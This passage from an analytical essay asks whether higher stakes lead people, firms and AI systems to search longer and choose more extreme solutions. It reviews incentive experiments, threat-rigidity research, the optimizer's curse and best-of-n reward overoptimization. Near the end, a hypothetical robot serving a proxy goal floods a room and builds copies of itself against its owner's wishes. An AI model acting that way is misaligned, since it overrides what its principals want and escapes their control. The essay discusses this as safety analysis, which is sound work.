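| Task | Seconds, small bonus | Seconds, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
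| Base rates, easier | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Card puzzle, easier | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |
| Anchoring | 98 | 121 | – | – |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test is statistically significant. Error rates under the large bonus still ranged from about 40% to 90%. In the anchoring task, Enke and colleagues found that students who started from an arbitrary number around 80 gave estimates about 30 higher than those who started from one around 20, whichever bonus they could win. Judging from average earnings, about 25% of students won the small bonus and 26% won the large one.

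The data rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points in the two abstract tasks, but in the easier versions the true improvement could be as large as the one in the Cognitive Reflection Test.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people overcome a hasty answer but doesn't give them a better way of looking at the problem. In the bat and ball problem, someone who thinks the ball costs 10 shillings can check that the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120, which is too much. But in the mammogram question, someone who has overlooked the 1% can recheck her arithmetic without noticing the mistake. Across the tasks, students who spent a minute longer on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

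Enke and colleagues told 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how people had done without a bonus, and offered $100 for the most accurate forecasts of the results with a small and a large bonus. The forecasters overestimated both how much performance would improve and how much longer students would think. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They expected response times to rise by around 25% with the small bonus and by another 40% to 60% with the large one.

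Enke and colleagues also count the anchoring result against Lieder's theory that anchoring comes from limited mental resources, which predicts that the first guess should matter less when accuracy pays more. The result is evidence against the theory, and it conflicts with Lieder's own experiments on bus arrivals. But students had to come within two of the right number to win. A student who had only a vague idea of Jupiter's distance was unlikely to get that close, however carefully she adjusted her guess, so the theory may predict only a small effect here.

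A rise of 39% is also much less than the simple models imply. Under the square-root rule, stakes a hundred times as high call for about ten times as much computation. Some of the difference could be because money is worth less to people who have more of it. But if students valued money by its logarithm and counted a month's income as their wealth, the large bonus would still be worth about 68 times as much to them as the small one, which calls for about eight times as much computation.

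### Counting draws instead of seconds

Response time is a rough measure of search. The times in Nairobi include reading the question, and a student may spend an extra minute rereading it, checking a sum or worrying about the money. Even if she thinks hard for the whole minute, her response time doesn't show whether she tried a new approach or repeated the old one.

Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, used a task in which each step of the search is visible. Students in Basel saw two decks of cards on a screen. Each draw showed a number of points, and students could draw as often as they liked without winning or losing money. They then chose one deck for a final draw that paid real money. In one problem, the first deck had a 10% chance of paying 32 points and otherwise paid nothing, while the second always paid 3.

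Students made a median of 11 draws per problem when each point was worth 0.05 Swiss francs (about 4 US cents), and 33 when each point was worth ten times as much. This threefold increase is close to what the square-root rule predicts, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) reports a range of 9 to 19 draws in comparable studies, with the median of 33 as the only exception.

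This agreement may be a coincidence. The two results come from separate studies of 44 and 39 students, and Hau and colleagues didn't assign people to them at random. In the better-paid study, students also had to estimate how often each outcome had come up, which gave them another reason to keep drawing. In the earlier experiment Hau and colleagues were repeating, students at the Technion in Israel made 15 draws for about 2 cents a point. They drew more cards for less money than the worse-paid group in Basel, so differences between groups of students also affect how many cards they draw.

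The extra draws made people more willing to gamble when the rare result was a prize and less willing when it was a heavy loss. With low pay, 15% of students chose the deck that might pay 32, and with high pay 36% did. Someone who draws five cards from that deck has a 59% chance of never seeing the 32, but with 16 cards the chance is 19%. When another problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, the share who chose the certain loss rose from 11% with low pay to 36% with high pay.

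This is some evidence against a simple version of the third premise, in which more search always draws people towards unusual options. In both problems, students who searched longer knew more about what the decks contained, and whether this made the long shot more attractive depended on what they found. The decks were fixed from the start, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes lead people to think of new options.

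More search soon made little difference. Hau and colleagues compared these choices with those of people who had read the exact odds. The average gap between the two groups was 27 percentage points with low pay and 13 with high pay. When the researchers required a third group to draw 100 cards, the gap was 17 points, no smaller than with 33 draws. Hertwig and Pleskac calculated how often someone would pick the better of two gambles by choosing the one with the higher average so far. That person would be right about 60% of the time after one draw from each gamble and 81% after seven, but going from 10 draws each to 20 adds only 2 points.

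They also suggest why people stop so early. Someone who draws seven cards from each deck in the first problem may see seven zeros and seven threes. The second deck then looks better by 3 points a draw, although the first is actually better by 0.2. Small samples tend to exaggerate differences, which makes the choice look easier than it is. When the choice looks obvious, another draw seems worth almost nothing, so multiplying the stakes by ten adds little reason to keep drawing. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, examined more than 70,000 choices and found that people who could stop when they liked typically explored too little to see every possible result.

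### When higher stakes also make the question easier

In a third experiment, higher stakes had no measurable effect on how long people thought. Huynh (2019), in *Effects of Incentives and Education on Financial Choices*, asked 2,009 online workers in the United States to choose health insurance for imaginary patients. They answered five questions, each with four plans. The patient's medical needs were certain, so the best plan was the one with the lowest total cost. Always choosing the best plan paid $3.50 on average in one group and $7 in the other.

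Random choices paid $2.25 in both groups, so the amount people could gain by thinking rose from $1.25 to $4.75, or nearly fourfold. Yet the higher-paid group took only about 3% longer, a difference well within the range of chance. A failure to notice how much was at stake doesn't seem to explain this. Huynh told half of each group the exact amounts, and about three-quarters of those people remembered them correctly afterwards, but they didn't spend any longer on the task either.

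The higher-paid group still did better, with about 1.6 correct answers out of five instead of 1.4. Huynh had raised the stakes by moving the prices of the plans further apart, which also made the best plan easier to identify. A $10 mistake in adding up the costs matters when two plans differ by $10 but not when they differ by $100. In a follow-up experiment, Huynh gave 603 new workers either the original questions or the easier ones, all at the lower rate of pay. Without any help, those with the easier questions did better and took no longer, so the improvement came from the questions, not the money.

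The lack of extra time is therefore weaker evidence against the second premise than it first seems. As in the simple models, wider gaps between the options reduce the need for evidence, which can cancel out the effect of higher stakes. The fairest comparison in Huynh's data is between people who had the same easy questions and worked examples but different rates of pay. Those offered more money spent about 36% longer on the task and gave 0.3 more correct answers. The groups were in different experiments, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it suggests that higher stakes increase effort when the difficulty stays the same.

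### High pay and worse performance

A 1999 survey by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, quoted by Enke and colleagues, also concluded that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives." Most experiments before the one in Nairobi compared small payments with none, so they couldn't show what effect a month's income would have.

Very large rewards can also make people perform worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) offered people in the United States and India payments ranging from small to very large by their usual standards. The tasks, such as memorizing sequences and throwing darts, tested memory, creativity and motor skill. With some important exceptions, people did worse when the reward was very large.

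The Nairobi students showed no clear sign of choking. Their scores on the two abstract tasks fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop. The type of task may be the reason they didn't choke. Worry can spoil a throw or make someone lose her place in a sequence, but a student with several minutes for a puzzle can recover from a lapse of attention. Even when people do choke, their worse performance isn't direct evidence that high stakes reduce search, because they may be thinking harder than usual. Some researchers do believe, however, that organizations under threat search less.

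Money can also change behaviour considerably when the question has no correct answer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Enke and colleagues cite several studies in which people played this game more selfishly when the sum was very large. People may want different things when more money is at stake, so such changes need not involve any extra search.

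### What another minute was worth

According to the first premise, an agent keeps thinking while another step is worth more than the time and effort it takes. The Nairobi results allow a rough check. Each question had a 50% chance of counting for payment, so if another minute raised a student's chance of a right answer by one percentage point, that minute would have been worth 65 shillings with the large bonus and 0.65 with the small one. A student who earned 12,000 shillings in 160 hours of work made 1.25 shillings a minute. By this estimate, another minute of thought was worth less than a minute's earnings with the small bonus and about 50 times a minute's earnings with the large one. The students had up to 100 minutes for the whole experiment, and none used all of it.

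The estimate could easily be too high. Students who took longer may have been more careful anyway, and each extra minute probably helps less than the one before. Students may also mind the effort of thinking hard more than the time it takes. Still, the gap is so large that they probably stopped too early, as the players with the widest range of rewards in the planning game seem to have done.

Overconfidence is a plausible reason. The students rated their confidence in their answers to the card puzzles at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, but only 14% of their answers to the abstract version and 57% of those to the easier one were correct. Their confidence was about the same with either bonus. The decision to stop depends on how much a person expects to gain from more thought, and a student who is nearly sure of her answer expects to gain very little, even when the prize is a hundred times as large.

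This could also explain why the response to higher stakes varies so much between experiments. In the planning game, players could see which locations they hadn't uncovered, and they clicked at least twice as often when the range of rewards was wider. People who draw cards know that a deck may hold something they haven't seen, and those in Basel drew three times as many cards for ten times the money. But a student answering the mammogram question gets no sign that she has overlooked something. If this explanation is right, the second premise holds for people mainly when they can tell that their present answer might be wrong, and higher stakes will widen the search least for someone who is confident in a wrong answer.

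## Newspapers that faced a threat to their survival

American newspapers in the 1990s had much more to lose than the students in Nairobi, who could lose only a bonus. Readers and advertisers could move to the internet, and a paper that lost enough of them would have to close. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert used interviews and company records to compare how eight newspaper organizations responded. When managers felt threatened, they spent more on online publishing but became less willing to try anything new with it.

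### More money for the same routines

Gilbert distinguished two ways a firm can fail to adapt. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a summary of this research from the business school ESCP, calls them resource rigidity and routine rigidity. Resource rigidity means that a firm keeps investing in the same things. Routine rigidity means that it keeps working in the same way, even though it may invest in something new.

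According to Gilbert, managers overcame resource rigidity only when they saw online publishing as a threat. Seeing it as an opportunity wasn't enough, since the print edition already made good money and the online business looked small beside it. But the same sense of threat made routines more rigid. Senior managers took over decisions about the new business, and the papers experimented less and relied more on what they already had. Newspapers that felt threatened tended to put their print edition on a website.

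The newspapers that escaped this had moved their online business into a separate unit, often under the influence of outsiders. Head office could still see a threat, and so keep funding the unit, while the people in it saw an opportunity and tried products that a printed paper couldn't offer.

The newspapers put more resources into the problem, which supports part of the argument that high stakes lead to extreme solutions. But those resources went into a narrower range of ideas, which counts against the third premise. The study covered only eight organizations and did not control which of them felt threatened. Managers who had already decided to spend heavily may have emphasized the threat to justify it.

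König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated the study with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, and found cases that Gilbert's theory couldn't explain. They concluded that "threat" combines the prospect of a loss with a feeling of having little control. In their cases, managers committed money in response to a prospective loss only when they felt a moderate degree of control. Managers could also commit money in response to a prospective gain, if they considered the change important and felt firmly in control of it.

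Metareasoning theory may explain part of this pattern. A manager who can't affect the outcome gains nothing from further thought or investment, as with the two identical sealed boxes, and one who is sure of her position may see no need to act. König and colleagues developed their theory from a few industries, so it needs testing elsewhere, but it suggests that the size of a threat is a poor guide to how an organization will respond.

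### How a threat could narrow the search

Gilbert's finding about routines fits an older idea. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organizations all respond to a threat to their vital interests in much the same way:

1. They take in less information. Their attention narrows and they use fewer sources.
2. Control tightens. Fewer people make the decisions, and those people are higher up.
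3. They fall back on the response they have practised most.

Suppose a factory loses its largest customer. The directors watch the weekly cash figures and stop reading reports from the sales staff. They insist on approving every purchase themselves. Then they cut costs in the way that got the factory through the last recession, although this time the customer left because a competitor had a better product.

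A well-practised response may be both the quickest and the best if the new threat resembles an old one. It does most harm when circumstances have changed so that it no longer works, which was roughly the newspapers' situation.

Staw and colleagues based their case on earlier work, including experiments on stress, and collected no new data. Not all later experiments support their conclusions. In a thesis by Laycock, people under threat did worse at a decision task but were less likely to stick with the same choice. In a second task, where the best choice could change, they reacted more strongly to feedback and tended more to choose whatever currently looked best. Higher stakes have a similar effect on choice in Ortega and Braun's model. So the individuals in these experiments don't seem to have become rigid, although their attention to short-term rewards didn't help them.

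### When poor results start a search

Richard Cyert and James March made almost the opposite prediction in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that a firm has an aspiration level, a target based on its own past results and those of similar firms. When results fall below the target, managers look for a solution until results recover. Cyert and March called this problemistic search.

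A firm of this kind is a satisficer, and it starts searching because it has fallen short of a target, not because the stakes are high. A company with a billion dollars at risk may search very little if it's meeting its targets. Cyert and March also expected a firm to search first near the problem and its current practice, and to look further away only if that failed. The strangest solutions would therefore come from firms whose ordinary remedies had already failed.

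March and Zur Shapira later explained how both predictions could be right. In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), they added a second reference point, the survival point, below which the firm ceases to exist. When managers focus on the target, they take more risks as results fall further below it, because only something new will close the gap. If they focus on survival instead, they take fewer risks as the firm's resources shrink towards the survival point, because a failed experiment could end the firm. As a crisis worsens, managers can therefore act boldly at first and then cautiously once their attention moves from the target to survival.

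Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested this idea in four randomized studies. In the first, people who focused on a target were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below the target than above it, as both theories predict.

Pino Audia and Henrich Greve looked for the effect in shipbuilding firms in *Less Likely to Fail* (2006). They measured risk-taking by whether a firm expanded its factories, which is expensive and hard to reverse. When results fell below target, small firms became less likely to expand, while large firms either didn't change or became more likely to. We would expect this if small firms have thinner reserves and are closer to the survival point. But building a bigger factory is a risk taken with a familiar product, so the result doesn't show how widely either kind of firm searched for ideas.

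### Weak effects in a large body of data

*Unfinished business* (2023) is the largest test of Cyert and March's prediction among recent reviews, a meta-analysis of 205 studies with about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. It counts many kinds of response, including research spending, strategic change and risk-taking. Responses increased as results fell further below target, but the average correlation was only −0.076. If shortfalls and responses were normally distributed, a firm with an above-median shortfall would have an above-median response about 52% of the time, compared with 48% for a firm with a smaller shortfall. Above the target, results and responses had no significant relationship overall.

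An earlier meta-analysis suggests that effects vary a good deal around the average. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, combined 263 results from 156 studies and found average effects ranging from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the type of firm, target and response. Another version of that work, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, reports stronger evidence that poor results affect search than that they affect what organizations change. This makes sense, because a firm can look at many alternatives and still carry on as before.

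These averages are a fair test of Cyert and March's theory but a poor test of threat rigidity, because most firms that miss a target are nowhere near closing. If responses rose with moderate shortfalls and fell again near bankruptcy, the many firms with moderate shortfalls would outweigh the few near bankruptcy, and the averages would look much the same.

Asija and Ringov provide more direct evidence in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*. They compared firms after an outside event had changed the situation of some of them (a quasi-natural experiment) and found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research and development less dynamic. This is better evidence of cause and effect than Gilbert's interviews, but the threat of losing knowledge may have effects that other threats don't.

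*Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of threat rigidity research by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), finds that many studies have not kept to the theory's assumptions and core arguments, and that the theory has developed little in more than four decades. It asks researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. I would therefore treat threat rigidity as something that sometimes happens to organizations, not as a law.

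### Caution when a loss could be fatal

Even when organizations do become rigid, they may not be reasoning badly, because they usually have evidence that a familiar option won't destroy the firm and no such evidence about an untested one.

Suppose a firm has reserves of 100 and must close if it loses them all. Closing would cost it 1,000, including its reserves and lost future earnings. A familiar method always gains 2. An untested method has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 10, so it gains 6 on average. Suppose also that these gains and losses are multiplied by k, while the reserves and the cost of closing stay the same.

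| Stakes, k | Expected result, familiar method | Expected result, untested method | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Untested |
| 9 | 18 | 54 | Untested |
| 10 | 20 | −120 | Familiar |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | Familiar |
| 40 | 80 | 120 | Untested |

At k = 10, a failure uses up the reserves, and the familiar method becomes the better choice. Once k passes about 33, the other method is better again, because the possible gain outweighs even the loss from closing. A firm that had to avoid ruin above all else would keep the familiar method however large k became.

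Unlike in the earlier models, k alone can change which option is best here, because the firm's ability to absorb a loss hasn't grown with the size of the loss.

The danger of ruin makes the familiar method a better choice for a firm that knows nothing more, but it also gives the firm good reason to think first, because it greatly increases the value of finding out more. Suppose the firm could pay 5 to learn beforehand whether the untested method would succeed. It would then use that method if the answer was yes and the familiar one if it was no. Before subtracting the price, this knowledge is worth 2.4 when k is 1, 21.6 when k is 9, and 64 when k is 10.

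Sensible caution can therefore explain why a threatened organization sticks to a familiar response, but usually not why it takes in less information. The exception is when delay is dangerous, as it was for Horvitz's patients. Bad reasoning seems a better explanation for Gilbert's newspapers, which committed more money to an untested business while running fewer experiments. A cautious firm would presumably have tried several cheap experiments first. Audia and Greve's small shipbuilders are a less clear case. They may have been panicking, or they may have correctly judged that they couldn't afford an empty factory.

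The case for the familiar option also depends on that option being safe. Suppose a firm with 60 in the bank must repay a loan of 100 next month, and its usual business will bring in only 20, so carrying on as usual will bankrupt it. If a long shot has a 10% chance of bringing in 50, a firm that cares only about survival should take it, even if the long shot loses money on average. Newspapers that expected print to keep shrinking were in a similar position, though their decline was slower. The wish to avoid ruin can therefore be a reason to choose either the most conventional option or a very unusual one.

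### Which causes a machine could share

Several explanations of rigidity depend on what threats do to people. Stress narrows attention, and managers may interpret bad results in a way that protects their opinion of themselves. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied creativity in a company that was cutting jobs, cite earlier findings that such companies suffer from more fear and less trust. A program that values search steps by a formula has no fear to narrow its attention and no reputation to defend. (A language model trained on human writing might imitate some of this behaviour, but that would be a separate effect.)

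Other explanations involve careers and office politics. Print managers may resist an online business that takes away their budgets, and directors may centralize decisions because they expect to take the blame. *Inertia and Incentives* argues that researchers should study an organization's incentives alongside how its members think, because neither economists nor organizational theorists can explain rigidity well on their own. *Unfinished business* found weaker responses to poor results in studies that accounted for chief executives' experience in the job (a correlation of −0.059, compared with −0.110 in other studies). It attributes this to overconfidence, but it compared groups of studies rather than experienced and inexperienced executives. Studies that included bonuses and share options did not differ significantly from others when performance was below target. None of this gives much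 reason to expect a single AI system to become rigid when more is at stake.

Two of the causes could also apply to artificial agents. An agent that has learned a reliable response may use it in an emergency if searching for a new one takes a lot of effort. An agent whose objective counts some losses as irrecoverable has the same reason for caution as the firm with limited reserves. If a designer can build in this caution, higher stakes might make the agent's choices more ordinary.

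How much protection this gives depends on what the agent regards as ruin. For the robot with the cauldron, ruin might be a cauldron that stays empty forever. The robot would then avoid untested ways of carrying water, but it would also have more reason to build the copies that would refill the cauldron, since they make that outcome less likely.

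## Whether more deliberation yields new options or closer scrutiny

The newspapers Gilbert studied put more money into a problem but tried fewer ideas, so extra effort doesn't always widen a search. An agent may change its choice by scrutinizing the candidates it already has, but it has to generate new ones to find a stranger candidate. The third premise, that more search yields candidates further from the ordinary, therefore depends on how agents divide their effort between scrutinizing and generating candidates, and on whether later candidates are stranger than earlier ones.

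### The first moves that players think of

Most decision experiments give people a list of options. In *Take The First* (2003), Johnson and Raab instead had handball players come up with their own options and then choose one. Experts stopped after three or four options and chose the first one more than 60% of the time. Experience explains this, because a familiar situation brings to mind the best-fitting option first, and later options get steadily worse. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, had already found that skilled chess players tend to think of their strongest moves first. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, found the same order in 73 children doing a soccer task.

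If later options are usually worse, there is little point in generating many of them. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested this with 34 chess players, ten of whom were international masters or grandmasters. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate before making a final choice. They listed about three moves on average, and quality fell from the first to the third. The extra minutes improved the choices of the weaker players but not those of the masters.

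Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players, most of them weaker than the original players. This time the first move players listed was not clearly better than the second, third or fourth, and they kept it as their final choice only 37% of the time. They kept it 28% of the time in the two positions that called for a tactical move, compared with 47% in the two that called for a long-term plan. Stronger players also listed more moves, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Trusting the first idea seems to work best for people who are already very good.

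In the same data, the players listed an average of 1.89 alternative moves in the first 45 seconds, but added only 0.53 in the next four minutes. Even so, the average expert rating of their preferred move rose from 2.32 to 2.93. Most of the extra time seems to have gone into scrutiny, and it helped. But the players had been told to spend those minutes working out the consequences of their candidate moves, so we can't tell how they would have divided the time themselves. The ratings also measure the quality of a move rather than how unusual it is.

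### Why familiar options come first

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues distinguish an option's general value, an average over past experience, from its value in the present situation, which takes effort to work out. They propose that people use general value to call a few options to mind, and only then work out which of those fits the situation. For example, someone who loves steak may think of serving it to a vegetarian guest, and then reject the idea.

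In one experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or took a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each one. They usually liked 66% of these dishes more than average, but only 49% were better than average for someone with the restrictions. Among the dishes they chose, 85% were better than average for someone with the restrictions.

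Other experiments used options with no natural appeal. People first learned a point value for each month. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months that had earned more points came to mind slightly more often, although people knew that the points no longer mattered. The very worst months also came to mind more often than middling ones, so past success can't fully explain which months people thought of.

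Morris and colleagues found that people typically considered two to four options, and more when they had more time. This supports part of the third premise, that longer deliberation produces more candidates. If options come to mind roughly in order of past success, the later ones should also have less of a track record, but a dish that someone has cooked less often is still far from an extreme solution.

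Their simulations suggest that stopping early is sensible. A simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and a fixed amount of time. Working out the present value of an action took one unit of time, and performing an action took 25. Unless general value was a perfect guide, the agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions each time. Considering all 1,000 was never the best policy. With only 20 possible actions, each of which took a long time to perform, considering all of them was reasonable but still not the best policy. Important decisions may therefore justify considering every option when there are few.

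All these people had experience with the kind of choice they were making. Someone without that experience can't rely on what worked before, and a program that generates candidates by some other method won't necessarily start with the ordinary ones.

### Students offered 32 gambles instead of two

Broader search can also make choices riskier without producing any better options. In *Information Overload or Search-amplified Risk?*, Hills, Noguchi and Gibbert gave 64 Warwick students sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gambles. Each gamble was a box on a screen that paid a fixed prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. Students could sample the boxes as much as they liked before playing one for real money. The gambles were all worth roughly the same on average, so a box that paid out one time in five might have a prize of 26, while one that paid out four times in five might have a prize of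 6.

With larger sets, students took more samples in total but fewer from each gamble, and left a larger share of the gambles untried. This combination favours long shots. A student who samples more gambles is more likely to see one pay a rare prize. If she has sampled that gamble only twice, a single win of 26 makes it seem to pay 13 on average, when its true average is about 5. Hills and colleagues call this search-amplified risk.

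As the sets grew, the gambles students chose had paid more in the samples they saw, but their true average value didn't rise. With 8 or more gambles, students were no better than chance at finding the most valuable ones. Students who relied on the averages they had seen ended up with nothing 56% of the time in the two largest sets, compared with 50% for random choice. This difference is modest and comes from only 26 of the students.

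In *Context effects and risk amplification*, Noguchi and Hills (2014) ran two experiments with 232 people in all, who chose from 2 options or from 32. Half the options were safe and paid out at least 80% of the time. The other half were risky and paid a larger prize at most 20% of the time. When people had to learn about the options by sampling, they chose risky ones more often from the larger set, whether the risky options were worth 10% more or 10% less on average than the safe ones.

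People who could read the exact odds of each option did not take more risks with the larger set. The larger set led people to choose long shots only when they knew too little about each option, and scrutiny can reduce that problem.

But it may take a lot of scrutiny. Suppose a safe option always pays $0.90 and a risky one has a 10% chance of paying $9. After one sample of each, there is a 10% chance that the risky option looks better than the safe one. With ten options of each kind, each sampled once, the chance that at least one risky option looks better is 65%. (Noguchi and Hills give 88%, but their calculation treats all 20 options as risky.) Even with 20 samples of every option, a single risky option has a 32% chance of looking better, and at least one of 16 risky options almost certainly will.

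These experiments varied the number of options, not the stakes, so they show how a broader search can affect a choice but not that higher stakes make people search more broadly.

### What scrutiny can repair

The students' mistake is a case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-rated option to be overrated. Suppose every plan an agent considers is worth 10, and its ratings contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The top-rated plan will have an average rating of 13.1 if the agent considers 10 plans, 15.0 if it considers 100, and 16.5 if it considers 1,000, but the plan will be worth 10 in each case.

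Real plans differ in value, so search usually helps. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 100 plans has, on average, a rating of 17.1 and a true value of 13.5. Its advantage over the average plan is about half what the agent thinks.

Scrutiny can correct this in two ways. The agent can rate the winning plan again from scratch. The new rating doesn't include the luck that put the plan on top, so it will be about 13.5 on average. Or the agent can move its ratings toward the average in advance. Half of the variation in the ratings here is error, so the agent should halve each rating's distance from the average of 10.

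Discounting matters most when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose the average plan is worth 10, an ordinary plan has a rating of 14 with a standard error of 1, and a strange plan has a rating of 16 with a standard error of 4. With the same spread of true values, the agent should keep four-fifths of the ordinary plan's lead over the average but only one-fifth of the strange plan's. The ordinary plan is then the better choice, with an estimated value of 13.2 against 11.2.

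An agent usually has more experience with ordinary plans, so its estimates of them should be more accurate. When the main risk is a bad estimate, careful thought will therefore tend to make the agent's choices more conventional, which is the opposite of what the third premise leads us to expect. But careful thought can also lead the agent to choose a strange plan. The value of such a plan is very uncertain, so checking it again could be very useful, and if it still looks best afterward, the agent should adopt it.

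### Keeping the best of many answers

A programmer can directly set how much computing power a language model spends generating answers. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The programmer could instead spend the same computing power on checking one answer line by line, or on having the model revise it.

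A simple formula gives how far best-of-n selection moves a model from its default behaviour. Rank every answer the model might give by its score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a particular one. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Ortega and Braun used to measure the work of thinking:

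departure from default = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact when no two answers tie and too high when some do. The last column of the table assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Answers sampled, n | Departure from default | Average score of the winner, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Sampling a hundred times as many answers moves the model about four times as far from its default. Best-of-n selection can make an answer at most n times as likely, because n × uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. If the model would give a particular answer once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 1,000 produces it at most about once in a thousand selections. Best-of-n selection can therefore make rare answers common, but not answers that the model would almost never give.

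Repeated revision has a much looser limit. Suppose the model writes ten revisions of an answer, keeps the highest-scoring one, writes ten revisions of that, and continues for ten rounds. The departures from each round can add up to 14 over these 100 revisions, compared with 3.62 for choosing the best of 100 separate answers. Each round starts from an answer that the model might never have written without the earlier selections. Repeatedly polishing one answer can therefore produce a less ordinary result than choosing among many separate answers.

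If the score is a good one, a large departure may just mean that the winning answer is unusually clear and accurate. Problems arise when the score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with the language models of the time. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one scoring model in place of human judgment and trained other models to imitate it. They then selected answers by the imitators' scores. As selection became stronger, the imitators' scores kept rising, while the original model's scores rose at first and then fell.

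For best-of-n selection, they found that the true score roughly followed

gain in true score = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the departure from default, and α and β depend on the imitator. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an invented example. The gain is 0.83 with 10 answers, reaches its peak of 1.00 at about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The first few answers bring most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow, because each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 to the departure. In the experiments, larger imitators generally gave better results. The original scoring model was itself only a substitute for people, so the study doesn't show where the peak would be if human beings judged the answers.

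A later theoretical paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the pattern. It proves that best-of-n selection with a flawed score can work very well if n is chosen correctly, but that quality can get worse when n is too large. The paper also proposes a more cautious selection method, whose guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows. This method discounts a high score when the model would rarely have given the answer by default, much as the agent with two plans discounted the strange one.

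Of the three cases, this one best supports the third premise, because here more search does move the final choice further from the default. It is also the case where a designer can most easily prevent that shift, by limiting n or using a more cautious rule. If an agent sets n for itself with something like Weitzman's stopping threshold, it will sample more answers when it values the outcome more, and with a flawed score it could go well past the peak without noticing.

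### What scrutiny cannot repair

The cauldron robot can't learn from checking its plans that nobody wanted a flood, because it judges every plan by its own goal. Better checking can even make a flood more likely. Suppose that, on the robot's own objective, flooding the room is worth 12 and adding four buckets is worth 10, and that its estimate of the difference has a standard error of 4. The robot will choose the flood 69% of the time. The other 31% of the time, it will misjudge which plan is worth more and add four buckets, as its owner wanted. If it averages four independent estimates, it will choose the flood 84% of the time, and if it averages 16, 98% of the time. The robot hasn't generated any new plans, and higher stakes would give it a reason to make the extra estimates.

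Scrutiny can also produce new options. A robot that asks what could go wrong with a full cauldron will think of leaks, evaporation and people who remove water, each of which suggests a precaution. The plan to build copies that keep refilling the cauldron is one such precaution. So an agent that sets out only to check its plan may end up with a very different one.

How much an agent with a flawed score benefits from scrutiny depends on how it uses the score. If it treats the score as evidence of what people want, a suspiciously high value is a reason to doubt that evidence, and the agent can correct for the optimizer's curse. If the score itself is the goal, a very high value is simply a success. Either kind of robot could ask the owner whether she minds a wet floor, but if she said yes, only the one that treats the score as evidence would have a reason to change its plan.

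## Reasoning models that must divide one token budget among exam questions

With best-of-n selection, the programmer decides how much computation to use. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, makes part of this decision itself because it can stop and answer at any point. If the first two premises apply to reasoning models, these models should stop when the benefit of further work no longer justifies the computation, and work longer on questions that matter more.

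Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. A model received all the questions and their point values at once, with a single budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Its instructions were to maximize its total score. It could answer the questions in any order, skip some, or return to them later.

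The researchers put together 50 exams of each length and gave them to seven models. Five had 7 to 32 billion parameters and open weights, which anyone can download. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

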